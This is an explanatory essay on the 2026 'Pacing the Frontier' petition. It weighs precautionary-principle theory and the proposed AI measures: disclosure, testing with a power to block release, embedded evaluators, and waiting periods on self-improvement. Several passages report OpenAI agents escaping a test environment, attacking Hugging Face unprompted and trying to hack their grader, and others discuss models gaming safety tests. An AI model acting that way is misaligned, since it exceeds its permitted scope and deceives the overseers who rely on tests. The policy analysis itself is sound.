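# From Agreed Caution to Policy: Choosing, Timing and Carrying Out Precautions on AI

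## What people agree on when they agree to be careful

A precaution is a step that lowers a risk before anyone has proved that the harm will happen. Governments take precautions over chemicals, fisheries and genetically modified crops, and many people now want them for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These people agree that caution is wise, but they agree much less about what anyone should do.

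The clearest example is *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Its only request is that the US government back an international effort to build technical and institutional tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that day and counted 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Among them are Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). The signatories are senior but make up a small share of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,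 by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a count based on LinkedIn headcounts in which they are 9.8% of Anthropic, 3.3% of OpenAI and 1.9% of Google DeepMind. The statement is therefore good evidence of what many leading researchers will sign, but weak evidence of what the average employee thinks.

### What the signatories are worried about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them are frontier developers. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the models improve, without necessarily stopping. A pause is a blunter measure that temporarily halts the training or release of models above some level.

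"Automated AI development" is the part that frightens people. To make a new model, a company's staff write code, design and run experiments, and use the results to decide what to try next. Models already do a good deal of this. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude, wrote in the comment he left with his signature that models do more of the experiment design and analysis every month, and that this has sped up the company's progress significantly. If that continues, better models will build still better models in less time, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Joseph is not sure "if or where it tops out."

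Safety work does not automatically speed up when AI development does. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend), described safety staff rushing every few months to head off new risks. He expects they will eventually hit problems that need more time. This concern became less hypothetical a week before the statement came out, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face.

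The signatories cite competition as the reason to go to a government rather than rely on company leaders to slow down themselves. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once.

### The ability to slow down, and a slowdown

The signatories ask for a capability, saying that society "may need the option to buy time," but they do not ask for a slowdown now. Some of the coverage got this wrong. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that top staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the request correctly and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and found that they did not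 want a pause. In her comment, Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, said she wants the tools built now and the decision on "when, or whether, to use" them made later, on rigorous evidence and with broad international consensus.

The mistake is understandable, because some signatories do want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Other signatories doubt that anyone can slow the race down safely.

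Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, did not know what form the tools should take. He was not sure that automated AI research was the right thing for the government to pace, and he hoped that the tools would not turn out "expansive or excessive." Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks that a careless attempt could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather any attempt be planned than improvised in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement mainly for making it common knowledge in the field that rivals also see a possible need to coordinate. He would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved, although the statement he signed is a petition to the government.

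A bill could easily divide these three. If it created a federal office well in advance, with broad powers over training runs, Sawyer would get the planning he wants, but the office would be close to what Achiam fears, and Schulman would probably ask why the companies had not had a chance to try first.

The signatories' public comments show a wide range of views, but only 70 of the original 1,134 signatories left one, so the comments don't show how common each view is. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but wrote that "much more clarity will be needed" on what the ability to pace the frontier means.

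### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades, mostly in environmental policy, about how to act on an unproven threat. Their work helps to show what the signatories of the July statement did and did not agree to, although the statement never uses the word "precaution".

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before the harm is certain. Much of its appeal comes from past failures to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the chance of harm while the link to lung disease lacked scientific proof, and by the time proof came it was often too late. The principle's first major appearance in an international treaty was in 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version to guide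 their regulation of pollutants.

The most often quoted wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage," states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation."

This version is weak because it rules out only one excuse for inaction. The philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions can still comply with it fully, provided they never cite scientific uncertainty as their reason.

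Six years later, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread centre in Racine, Wisconsin, and wrote a stricter principle. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment," even without full scientific proof of cause and effect. It drops Rio's requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

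A version of the precautionary principle is strong if it shifts the burden of proof. Usually the proposal is that a technology's proponent must show safety to some stated standard, where previously an opponent had to show danger to some stated standard. Critics take the popular demand to "prove that it's safe first" to mean proof beyond all doubt, which no new technology could provide, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reading a common misconception. Shifting the burden also gives companies a reason to investigate safety, whereas a company whose product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise may prefer not to look. For AI, a strong version would require a frontier developer to show that a model met a safety standard before training or releasing it.

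The July signatories' statement belongs with the weak versions, and in one way it is milder than Rio, since it does not object to postponing an actual restriction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), draws a stronger conclusion from the same uncertainty. It argues that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already oblige states to regulate against the risk that AI causes human extinction, though it grants that exactly what the principle means in law is still disputed. Even if every court accepted this argument, governments would still have to decide which regulations to write.

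### Damage, knowledge, remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson worked out what the many versions of the principle have in common. On his analysis, which Turner and Hartzell summarise, every version has three parts. The damage condition specifies the harmful effect that an activity might have. The knowledge condition sets how much anyone must know about the causal link between the activity and the harm. The remedy is what people should do once both conditions hold, and it can be anything from ending the activity, through regulating it, to funding research on alternatives. As a formula:

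*If activity A threatens damage D, and the evidence linking A to D reaches level K, then do R.*

A decision-maker cannot act on a rule that leaves out any of these, and changing any of them produces a different rule. If D is "any harm," K is "bare possibility" and R is "ban it," the rule forbids almost everything. If R is still a ban but K is raised to "proof," the rule never applies to a one-time catastrophe until the catastrophe has happened. The philosopher Daniel Steel therefore adds a requirement of proportion. A precaution must not violate the rule used to justify it, and people should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

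Here are the two environmental wordings and the July statement, taken apart in Manson's way.

| | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat, short of full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, none named |
| Wingspread Statement | Any harm to human health or the environment | A threat, with some causal links unproved | Precautionary measures, none named; burden of proof on the proponent |
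| *Pacing the Frontier* | AI progress outruns people's ability to understand or control the systems | A "real risk" whose size is hard to predict | An effort to develop tools for pacing, none named |

The July statement has a damage condition, but it is vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could cover anything from today's security failures to machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase is ambiguous, but thought the drafters were right to make it so. On either reading, the central fear is of systems that nobody understands or controls. The statement also has a knowledge condition, which is easy to meet. The signatories give no probability. They think that a plausible mechanism, plus the companies' own belief that they may be close to automating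 research, is enough to justify getting ready.

The statement specifies almost no remedy. Manson's list of remedies includes research, so the preparation the signatories want this year can fairly be called one. But they want the tools for some later use, which the statement doesn't specify. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four things that "precautionary measure" can mean: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm while the activity goes on, and arranging in advance to repair it. A ban on training models above a certain size would be abstention. Safety tests before release would make harm less likely, limits on who may use a model would reduce it, and a compensation fund would help to repair it. These measures would cost different companies very different amounts. A tool for pacing would most naturally serve abstention, but the statement doesn't specify how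 much abstaining anyone would have to do.

Rio and Wingspread name no measures either, but they are general principles, and their drafters could leave the particulars to laws about specific hazards. The July statement concerns one hazard, and it leaves out measures partly for political reasons. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, thinks that even the word "stop" would have lost it many signatures, and that specifying the interventions would have been a serious mistake. It also leaves them out partly because nobody knows what would work. Turner and Hartzell noticed that the knowledge condition and the remedy conflict, because the less evidence a rule demands before it applies, the less anyone will know about which measure is effective when it does apply. Runaway self-improvement is an extreme case, since nobody has seen it happen and so nobody has tested a way to stop it.

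Turner and Hartzell accept that a vague principle can express a shared commitment well even if it guides decisions poorly. The July statement has done this well, but it has also left its supporters free to decide on the remedy for themselves. On 4 August the New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, backed it and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI," although the signatories had not asked for mandatory rules.

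### Content, timing and implementation

In September the leaders of rival AI companies went further and endorsed slower development, again without agreeing on how to achieve it. Amodei has since set out his own proposals, most recently in an essay that Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed on 2 December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Three questions remain open, and the July signatories had already given incompatible answers to each.

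People who agree to be careful can still differ on what the measure should be and how much it should restrict. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even "an indefinite ban on AI development." Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down does not mean doing less research. She wants the industry to move more of its effort into safety.

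People can also disagree about timing. Two people who agree completely about the danger, and even about the measure, can still differ by years on when it should begin or end. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe that the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants to keep the option of slowing down. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

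The last is implementation, which covers who carries the measure out, with what authority, and how anyone checks that the others are complying. Schulman prefers voluntary design by the companies, but Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thinks the risks are too consequential to leave to voluntary commitments and wants binding oversight now. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start domestically, by making companies disclose more about their training runs and internal use of models. His colleague Dean Ball thinks participation by the United States and China would be enough to begin with, while Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

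## Why agreement on the danger does not pick the precaution

Even if everyone who signed the July statement agreed on exactly how dangerous advanced AI is, they would still have to choose a measure, and the precautionary principle might not help them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument for this doubt when writing about arsenic, nuclear power and genetically modified food.

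### Precautions carry risks too

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle is incoherent because there are risks on every side of a choice and precautions create dangers of their own. He had already made this argument in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He is criticizing the strong version of the principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. The risk only has to meet a low bar of scientific plausibility.

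Regulating a risky activity usually creates plausible risks of its own. If a regulation might plausibly cause deaths, a rule against taking plausible risks forbids it. The same rule also forbids leaving the activity alone, and every option in between. Sunstein complains that the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all."

Regulation can do harm by taking away a benefit. Requiring long tests of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but delays their access to good ones. Regulation can also push people towards a harmful substitute. A country that gives up nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal. When the US government considered cutting the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, the expected cost was over $200 million a year, and the change might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. The head of the Environmental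 Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water companies and that people would then dig wells with even more arsenic in them.

Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at one risk at a time, usually the one that comes most easily to mind. They also feel a loss more strongly than a gain they never received.

AI has the same structure. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might escape human control, so a strong principle would forbid building it. But opponents of a ban can also point to dangers. The American Enterprise Institute, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China." In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that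 will otherwise prove fatal." The condition is ordinary mortality, and superintelligence might do a lot to postpone death.

Sunstein does not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's. For those, he suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify research, somewhat stronger evidence disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulation. His objection therefore doesn't apply to the July statement, but only because the statement requires no particular action.

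Defenders of the precautionary principle call Sunstein's strong version a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein's argument depends on two unstated assumptions, that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are typically about equal. Most real formulations mention only severe dangers. Daniel Steel re-examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all. Where they had, the rules were mostly mild and easy to reverse, like a warning label on American products containing saccharin. This is decent evidence that governments have more often erred by waiting. It's less reassuring about a pause on frontier AI, which would cost far more than a label and might let a less careful rival take the lead.

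### Steel's tests of consistency and efficiency

Steel accepts in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the paralysis objection needs a better answer than it usually gets. One common answer is to ignore any risk that doesn't meet a minimum standard of evidence. Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the harms of the precaution also meet that standard.

His own answer is that precautions must be proportionate, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a rule must not forbid the precaution it justifies. Efficiency means that the cheapest consistent precaution should be chosen.

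A government might try to justify pausing alone with the rule "if an activity might possibly lead to human extinction, don't do it." But pausing alone might also lead to extinction, if a reckless rival then builds superintelligence first, so the rule forbids the pause it was supposed to justify. Raising the knowledge condition from "possibly" to "according to good scientific evidence" can change this result. If the evidence about building superintelligence meets this standard and the evidence about the rival does not, the rule allows the pause. If both meet it, the rule still forbids the pause, and the government has to look at other measures, such as safety tests that don't give up the lead.

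Steel also recommends an order for these choices. He would first pick a safety target and define harm as missing it, then use the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives a consistent rule.

This prevents paralysis, since a rule can no longer both justify and condemn the same measure, but it leaves open where the target should be. In *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, a largely admiring review of Steel's book, Munthe (2015) objects that people can set the harm and knowledge conditions in innumerable ways, each of which may recommend a different precaution with very different burdens. Steel's tests can screen measures only after somebody has chosen a rule, and Munthe thinks that only ethics can guide that choice.

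### Choosing by the worst case

Another way to make precaution exact is the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is too cautious as a general rule. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, even when the 15 is almost certain.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the options they reject could end unacceptably, and the outcomes considered are realistic.

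When all four hold, the cautious choice is hard to argue with. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. For superintelligence, the first condition seems to hold, but people dispute the second, since someone who expects AI to cure most diseases cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. Steel objects more generally that the four conditions describe an easy decision. Rules that normally lead to different choices from maximin lead to the same one there, so the easy case gives little guidance about hard ones.

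Two people who agree on how bad each outcome would be, and who both want to be careful, can still make opposite choices if they follow different cautious rules. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and people can treat it with iron acetate, which will do some harm to animals that drink the water. The treatment may save the lake, it may fail, or it may be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway. Hansson scores a dead lake at -12 and the harm to animals at -5. The worst result is -17 with treatment and -12 without it, so someone following maximin, which compares only the worst results, would leave the lake alone. Minimax regret instead compares how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. That difference is at most 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it alone, so someone following minimax regret would treat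 it.

Making the principle more exact doesn't necessarily help. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, studies a version that rejects whichever of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe and allows either if the chances are equal. If two policies have the same chance of catastrophe but one has better odds of a good result otherwise, the rule allows either, although picking the worse one would be perverse. Stewart proves that this conflict remains even when people can't compare every likelihood or value, the situation in which defenders had hoped the principle would be most useful. He grants that other considerations could break the tie, but he proves a similar result for a second version with no rule about ties. If costs and benefits break the tie, people also have to agree about those.

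### An illustration with three measures

The numbers in this example are invented. Everyone agrees there is a 5% chance of losing 1,000 units, so the expected loss is 50. They are considering three measures: a duty to report on dangerous capabilities, safety tests backed by a power to block release, and a pause. The value of a measure is the expected loss it prevents minus its cost.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Expected loss prevented | Net value |
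|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 1 | 5% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Testing with power to block | 8 | 30% | 15 | 7 |
| Pause, if rivals join | 20 | 60% | 30 | 10 |
| Pause, if rivals do not join | 20 | 10% | 5 | -15 |

Let *q* be the chance that rivals join. The pause is then worth

10*q* - 15(1 - *q*) = 25*q* - 15.

This is positive when *q* is above 0.6 and exceeds the 7 from testing when *q* is above 0.88. Someone who puts *q* at 0.9 ranks the pause first, at 7.5, while someone who puts it at 0.5 ranks the pause below doing nothing, at -2.5. The two are equally afraid of AI and disagree only about other governments and companies.

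Steel's tests don't remove the disagreement, because even if all three measures pass the consistency test, the choice among them depends on the safety target. If the target is a risk below 4.8%, the cheapest adequate measure is reporting, which lowers the risk to 4.75%. A target of 4% requires testing, which lowers it to 3.5%, and a target of 2.5% requires a pause that rivals join. Applied literally, maximin does even worse. The loss could still happen under every measure, so the worst case is a loss of 1,000 plus the cost of any precautions, and the maximin choice is to spend nothing.

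People can also disagree about the other columns. If testing removed only 15% of the risk, its net value would be slightly negative. If a pause cost 10, it would beat testing whenever *q* was above 0.48.

In practice, nobody has good figures for any of these columns. How much risk a pause removes depends partly on what people do during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research. A pause that puts all of it into serving customers only postpones the danger of building a stronger model, and keeps the existing models, which have their own risks, running for longer. If the company puts everything into safety research before resuming development, the chance of catastrophe can fall from 75% to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity for which that plan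 works.

These figures are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. In his scenario, the company must halve the danger almost six times to stay within a monthly risk limit. At the productivity he assumes, this takes at least 17 months, and development can last no more than 30 months in total. At half that productivity, it would take about 34 months, so no policy could meet both the limit and the deadline. Two regulators could therefore accept Gan's 75% and still disagree about whether his plan was possible, if they disagreed about how productive safety research is.

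The downsides of precaution are just as disputed. Bostrom counts the years of life that people alive today would lose by waiting for superintelligence, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system, leaves the length of the stop to world leaders, who would have to weigh the risks and benefits of each option.

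The example may overstate the value of pausing while rivals continue, since it assumes that pausing alone still removes a little risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI pauses, a leader who pauses alone loses the lead after about 12 months, mostly because the model assumes that the follower takes 12 months to catch up. But if being overtaken is dangerous, the last row of the table has the wrong sign. If pausing alone *raises* the risk by 10%, the pause is worth 35*q* - 25, so *q* has to be above 0.71 for the pause to be worth doing and above 0.91 for it to beat testing.

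### When nobody agrees on the size of the loss

The figure of 1,000 is the least realistic part of the example. Economists can put a price on a risk of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, he thinks this could justify spending 5% of national income a year to reduce it, depending on how effective the spending is. His estimate places no value on future generations, and anyone who does value them will want to spend much more. Bostrom's analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is also limited to people already alive, and he warns that it leaves out other important factors.

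Other people would refuse to name a number, because they think that no benefit could make up for human extinction, but they can still use part of the table. If only the risk matters, a pause is better than testing when *q* is above 0.4, because it removes 10% plus 50*q*% of the risk on average and testing removes 30%. When *q* is below 0.4, testing removes more of the risk and costs less, so it is better however terrible the loss is. If everyone agrees that the loss is at least 1,000, its exact size can change which measure is better only when *q* is between 0.4 and 0.88.

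*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends an intermediate position, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes even when people know the probabilities. A simple way to do this here is to count the loss double, and the pause then beats testing when *q* is above 0.64.

### Measures in combination

The table also compares the measures as alternatives, although a government could adopt several. Suppose each one removes its share of whatever risk the others leave. Reporting and testing together cost 9, remove 33.5% of the risk and are worth 7.75, more than either alone. Adding a pause to testing is harder to justify than it appears from the table, because testing has already removed some of the risk the pause would have removed. The pause is worth adding only when *q* is above 0.94.

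But measures can also make each other work better. Reporting is worth little by itself, yet rivals might be more willing to join a pause if reports showed them what everyone else was doing. At a *q* of 0.85, the best package is reporting with testing, at 7.75. If the reports raised *q* to 0.95, the best package would be reporting with a pause, at about 8.8.

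## The main measures on offer and what each one does

There are real proposals for reporting, testing and a pause, as well as for measures that fall between them or go beyond them. They range from requiring a company to publish its own test results to banning superintelligence. The stricter measures address different problems from the lighter ones. A disclosure rule helps when outsiders don't know what a company is doing, but it doesn't stop a rival country from carrying on if another country stops. A treaty is meant to address that problem.

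Many of the lighter proposals come from two essays by Amodei. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The other is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack their grader. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

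Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when others were calling for one, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn more from today's models, so he believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
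2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress," with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Nobody has to take the steps strictly in order. Anthropic committed itself to the first, which was the only one it could take alone.

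The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines a federal law. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

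### Disclosure and incident reporting

A disclosure rule requires a company to report what it is doing but does not otherwise restrict it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require frontier developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results. They would also have to set out in a public safety framework how they assess catastrophic risks, and describe what individual models can do, and what dangers they pose, in documents called system cards. California and New York already require this much. Anthropic would add regular reports on each developer's overall level of risk.

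Amodei's first principle starts the duty earlier. Companies would have to assess risks "each time they commence training or internal deployment" of a new frontier model (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and the company would publicly disclose any serious incident attributed to the model. Starting earlier matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test environment, and a duty tied to commercial release could easily miss such a case.

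Reporting a danger is the least burdensome measure. It takes staff time, and it may embarrass the company or give attackers useful information. Its main benefit is that regulators, customers and other companies learn of the danger and can respond to it. For example, one company's report of an escaped agent can lead its rivals to check their own test environments.

Checking is the weak point, because the company itself writes the assessment, decides which incidents are serious and judges whether its model caused them. It can comply by publishing a long, uninformative document, and it can avoid reporting incidents by not looking hard for them. Amodei would keep ordinary liability law alongside any AI statute. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that a company that complied with the statute should still be responsible for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. This liability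 would give the company a reason to look for problems, although it might also make its lawyers wary of recording them.

### Tests that can stop a model

Under Amodei's second principle, government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would have to test every frontier model. If a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public," the government could block its commercial release, its training, or its use inside the company. The government would have to follow a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. The measure is meant for cases where a company knows about a risk and goes ahead anyway, because it has judged its own product too kindly or because a rival is about to release something similar.

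How much such a law would do depends on its details. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was pitching to lawmakers. Under the draft, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it might cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

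Under that draft, independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the company and its models. The company may pay them, provided this doesn't affect their independence. An evaluator who finds a danger of the required size has 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. The department must then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who decides whether to stop the release. No other agency may suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

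Both versions combine tests with a power to block, but the November one would let an official do much more, because "unacceptable risk" has no minimum number of deaths and an administrative process doesn't have to start in court. In Manson's terms, the October draft sets the damage condition high and leaves the government to prove its case. The November essay lowers that condition but doesn't clearly require the company to prove that the model is safe.

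The drawback of a mandatory test is delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect and refuse dangerous requests, improve, and that Amodei calls such delays costly in the essay. A mandatory test would impose similar delays on companies that didn't choose them.

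A model can pass a safety test without being safe. A developer can prepare it for the known questions or change it after the test. The model may also interfere, as OpenAI's agents tried to do with their grader. Even without cheating, a test may leave the model's safety in doubt. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the power to block but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

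### Evaluators inside the company

A test examines a model at one moment, usually when it is nearly finished. It can't show whether the company kept its safety promises in the months before, or what its staff are doing with the model now. Amodei proposes checking these things with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company much as employees do.

In the September essay, evaluators check that the company is following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment in both the training process and finished models. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. In the November version, a law would require every frontier company to admit evaluators, who would judge whether its risk controls were adequate and "operate as described." Anthropic has brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates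 AI models, along with SecureBio and Accenture.

Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and that seems right. Suppose a company promises not to use its newest model for research for two months. The company will say in its published documents that it kept the promise. Someone who can read its internal records and talk informally with its engineers has a much better chance of finding out whether it did than someone who reads only those documents.

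But evaluators can't stop anything unless someone gives them that power or acts on what they report. A bank supervisor has a regulator's authority, while an evaluator invited by the company may have only a contract. Embedded evaluators are therefore most effective when a law connects their findings to the power to block, and without such a law they only provide better disclosure.

They also require the company to give up some secrecy, because an evaluator who understands the training process well enough to judge it knows things that a competitor would pay for. A company could evade them by formally granting broad access and doing its most sensitive work elsewhere. Even if the company doesn't try this, evaluators who spend years among friendly colleagues and need the company's cooperation to do their jobs may become reluctant to write a damaging report.

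### A speed limit on self-improvement

Unlike these measures, Amodei's fourth principle directly limits how quickly AI improves. He describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At the mild end, companies have for years used models to make their chips do arithmetic more efficiently or to write code that filters data. At the other end, models would build their successors, which would build theirs, without any human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI," says that AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon, and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to try.

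To draw a line between the two, he proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his description of it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop."

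Research continues during the wait, with the previous model doing the work. The delay therefore depends on how much better the new model is. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *W* days costs the company

*W*(1 - 1/*s*)

days of progress. Take an invented value of 1.5 for *s*. In 60 days with the old model, the company does what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so it loses 20 days. With a 14-day wait it loses fewer than 5. The loss recurs with every generation, so after six generations the totals are 120 days and 28 days.

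The rule also has the attractive feature of slowing a company most when the loop is running fastest. In the formula, *s* is close to 1 if the new model is hardly better at research, so the company loses almost no time by waiting. It loses nearly the whole 60 days if the new model is far better.

More detailed forecasts give delays of a similar size. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would put off superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would put off the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland says his figures are highly uncertain. Still, these delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in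 September. Waiting periods would have to be much longer, or be combined with other measures, to gain that much time.

Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment. Under it, Anthropic promises not to apply a new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), but safety research can use the model straight away. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) presents the gap between this commitment and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of the competitive pressure on the company.

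Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Although the postponement is longer than a 14-day wait, Lifland's modelling suggests that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because other research continues in the meantime.

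The benefit of the six weeks also depends on the work done during them. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, following dozens who moved earlier. If their work is useful, the pause could reduce risk by more than a delay of two or three days in capabilities would on its own.

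A waiting period wouldn't necessarily cost much revenue, since Amodei's wording doesn't stop a company from selling the new model while it waits. The easiest way to avoid the wait is to improve models in small steps, none of which is "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland's estimates are based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. A company could also describe its work as safety research. Much of the same engineering serves both safety and capabilities, and only someone inside the company could tell which of the two a project was mainly for.

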